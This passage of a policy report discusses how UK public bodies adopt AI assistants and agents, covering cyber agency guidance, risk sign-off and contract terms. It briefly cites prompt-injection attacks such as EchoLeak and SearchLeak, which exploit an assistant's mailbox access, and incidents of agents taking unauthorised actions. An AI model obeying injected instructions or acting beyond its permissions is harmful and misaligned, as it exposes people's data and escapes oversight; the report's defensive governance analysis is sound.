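Better terms for handling data could address the House's objection from 2024. They would protect less against prompt injection, because an attack like EchoLeak uses a mailbox that the assistant has permission to read. Aim Labs demonstrated EchoLeak in the same month that House staff began testing, and Varonis published SearchLeak while the pilot was running. Both attacks relied on the kind of access the House was granting. Limiting the number of licences and the length of the pilot reduced the risk and made withdrawal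 easier.

### Where cyber agencies draw the line on agents

The most detailed official advice on agents is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which it wrote with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies tell organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency (quoted by TinyFish). They also suggest considering alternatives to agents for repetitive work, including dropping low-value tasks.

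The agencies advise starting with low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data and expanding an agent's autonomy later. According to TechInformed, the agencies also advise against giving agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems.

The NCSC's own guidance adds a minimum condition. An agent "is not ready for deployment" if an organisation can't understand, monitor or contain what the agent does, as quoted in Greenberg's *NCSC Releases New Guidance on Secure Agentic AI Deployment*. Agents can act faster than people can review their actions, which makes this condition harder to meet, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* explains.

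On 20 August 2026 the NCSC published further advice after several incidents in which AI models and agents took unauthorised actions. It recommended sandboxing, human oversight and tightly controlled access, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that organisations should also decide how much autonomy an agent needs and be able to shut it down in an emergency. The NCSC described the advice as interim, with formal guidance still to come.

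By these standards, a benefits department could start with an agent that sorts general enquiries and suggests published guidance, where staff can easily correct a mistake. It shouldn't start with one that has free access to claims. The redesigned correspondence assistant reads sensitive letters, but it has very little autonomy because ordinary software chooses its steps and a caseworker approves each reply. An agent that changed claimants' bank details would be too risky, since the department might never recover a payment sent to a fraudster.

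### Who signs for the risk

In the UK, a service owner must know what technology the service uses, what could go wrong and how to reduce the risks, according to *Using artificial intelligence (AI) in services*. The team must also consult a security professional and be prepared to stop using AI. The UK Government adds in its playbook that a department should have an AI review board or a programme board, with a documented way to escalate problems.

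The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* says that publishing a record of a tool is meant to help senior risk owners "take meaningful accountability" for its use. Naming the risk owner in a public record is a start, but it doesn't show which risks that person accepted. In Ireland, NCSC-IE warns that unclear governance at the design stage can leave gaps in accountability. It also notes that management boards will have wider responsibilities under NIS2, the EU's cyber security directive.

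The director in charge of benefits letters would be a sensible person to sign the risk acceptance document for the correspondence assistant. The risk of a false summary remains High even in the redesigned assistant, so the document should describe that risk plainly as well as rate it, and require caseworkers to read the evidence themselves before making a decision. It should also describe how the team tested the assistant and what would make the department switch it off, such as a reply that contains someone else's address. The approval should expire when the model changes, because the tests were run on the old one.

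The director accepts this risk on behalf of other people. GOV.UK Chat's users opt in and can check the linked guidance, but a claimant who writes to the department can't choose whether a model reads the letter. That is a good reason to demand stronger evidence for the correspondence assistant than for a public chatbot.

### What a buyer can demand

The department can't judge the remaining risk of a product if the supplier keeps the relevant facts to itself. The UK Government notes in its playbook that contracts can require suppliers to provide the information that goes into a public transparency record. GOV.UK Chat's record includes the exact version of the model, the system's structure and the results of security tests, so a buyer can reasonably ask for the same. Three further terms would deal with problems that the Copilot attacks and recent model changes exposed:

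| Term | What the department should ask for | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of flaws | Prompt notice of any flaw that could have exposed its data, even after a server-side fix, with the dates the flaw began and ended | Microsoft's public record of SearchLeak gave customers one sentence of description |
| Access to logs | Prompts, retrieved documents, tool calls and outgoing requests from the supplier's servers | A customer's own network logs would have missed the theft in one of the ReLeak attacks |
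| Notice of model changes | The model's name and version, a warning before any change, and time to test the new version | A supplier can replace the model inside a product without renaming the product |

The contract should state each notice period in days. It should also require the supplier to preserve logs when it discovers a flaw, since the logs may otherwise expire before the customer hears about the flaw.

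A small public body may not be able to negotiate any of this with a large supplier. NCSC-IE's survey respondents listed help with procurement among the support they most wanted. Joint purchasing could give small bodies more bargaining power, and a department can also choose a setup that relies less on the contract. GDS runs Claude inside its own Amazon account, calls a dated version of the model and stores the questions, answers and model responses itself, so it doesn't have to ask a supplier what its users typed or which model answered them. It still depends on Amazon and Anthropic to report flaws in their systems.
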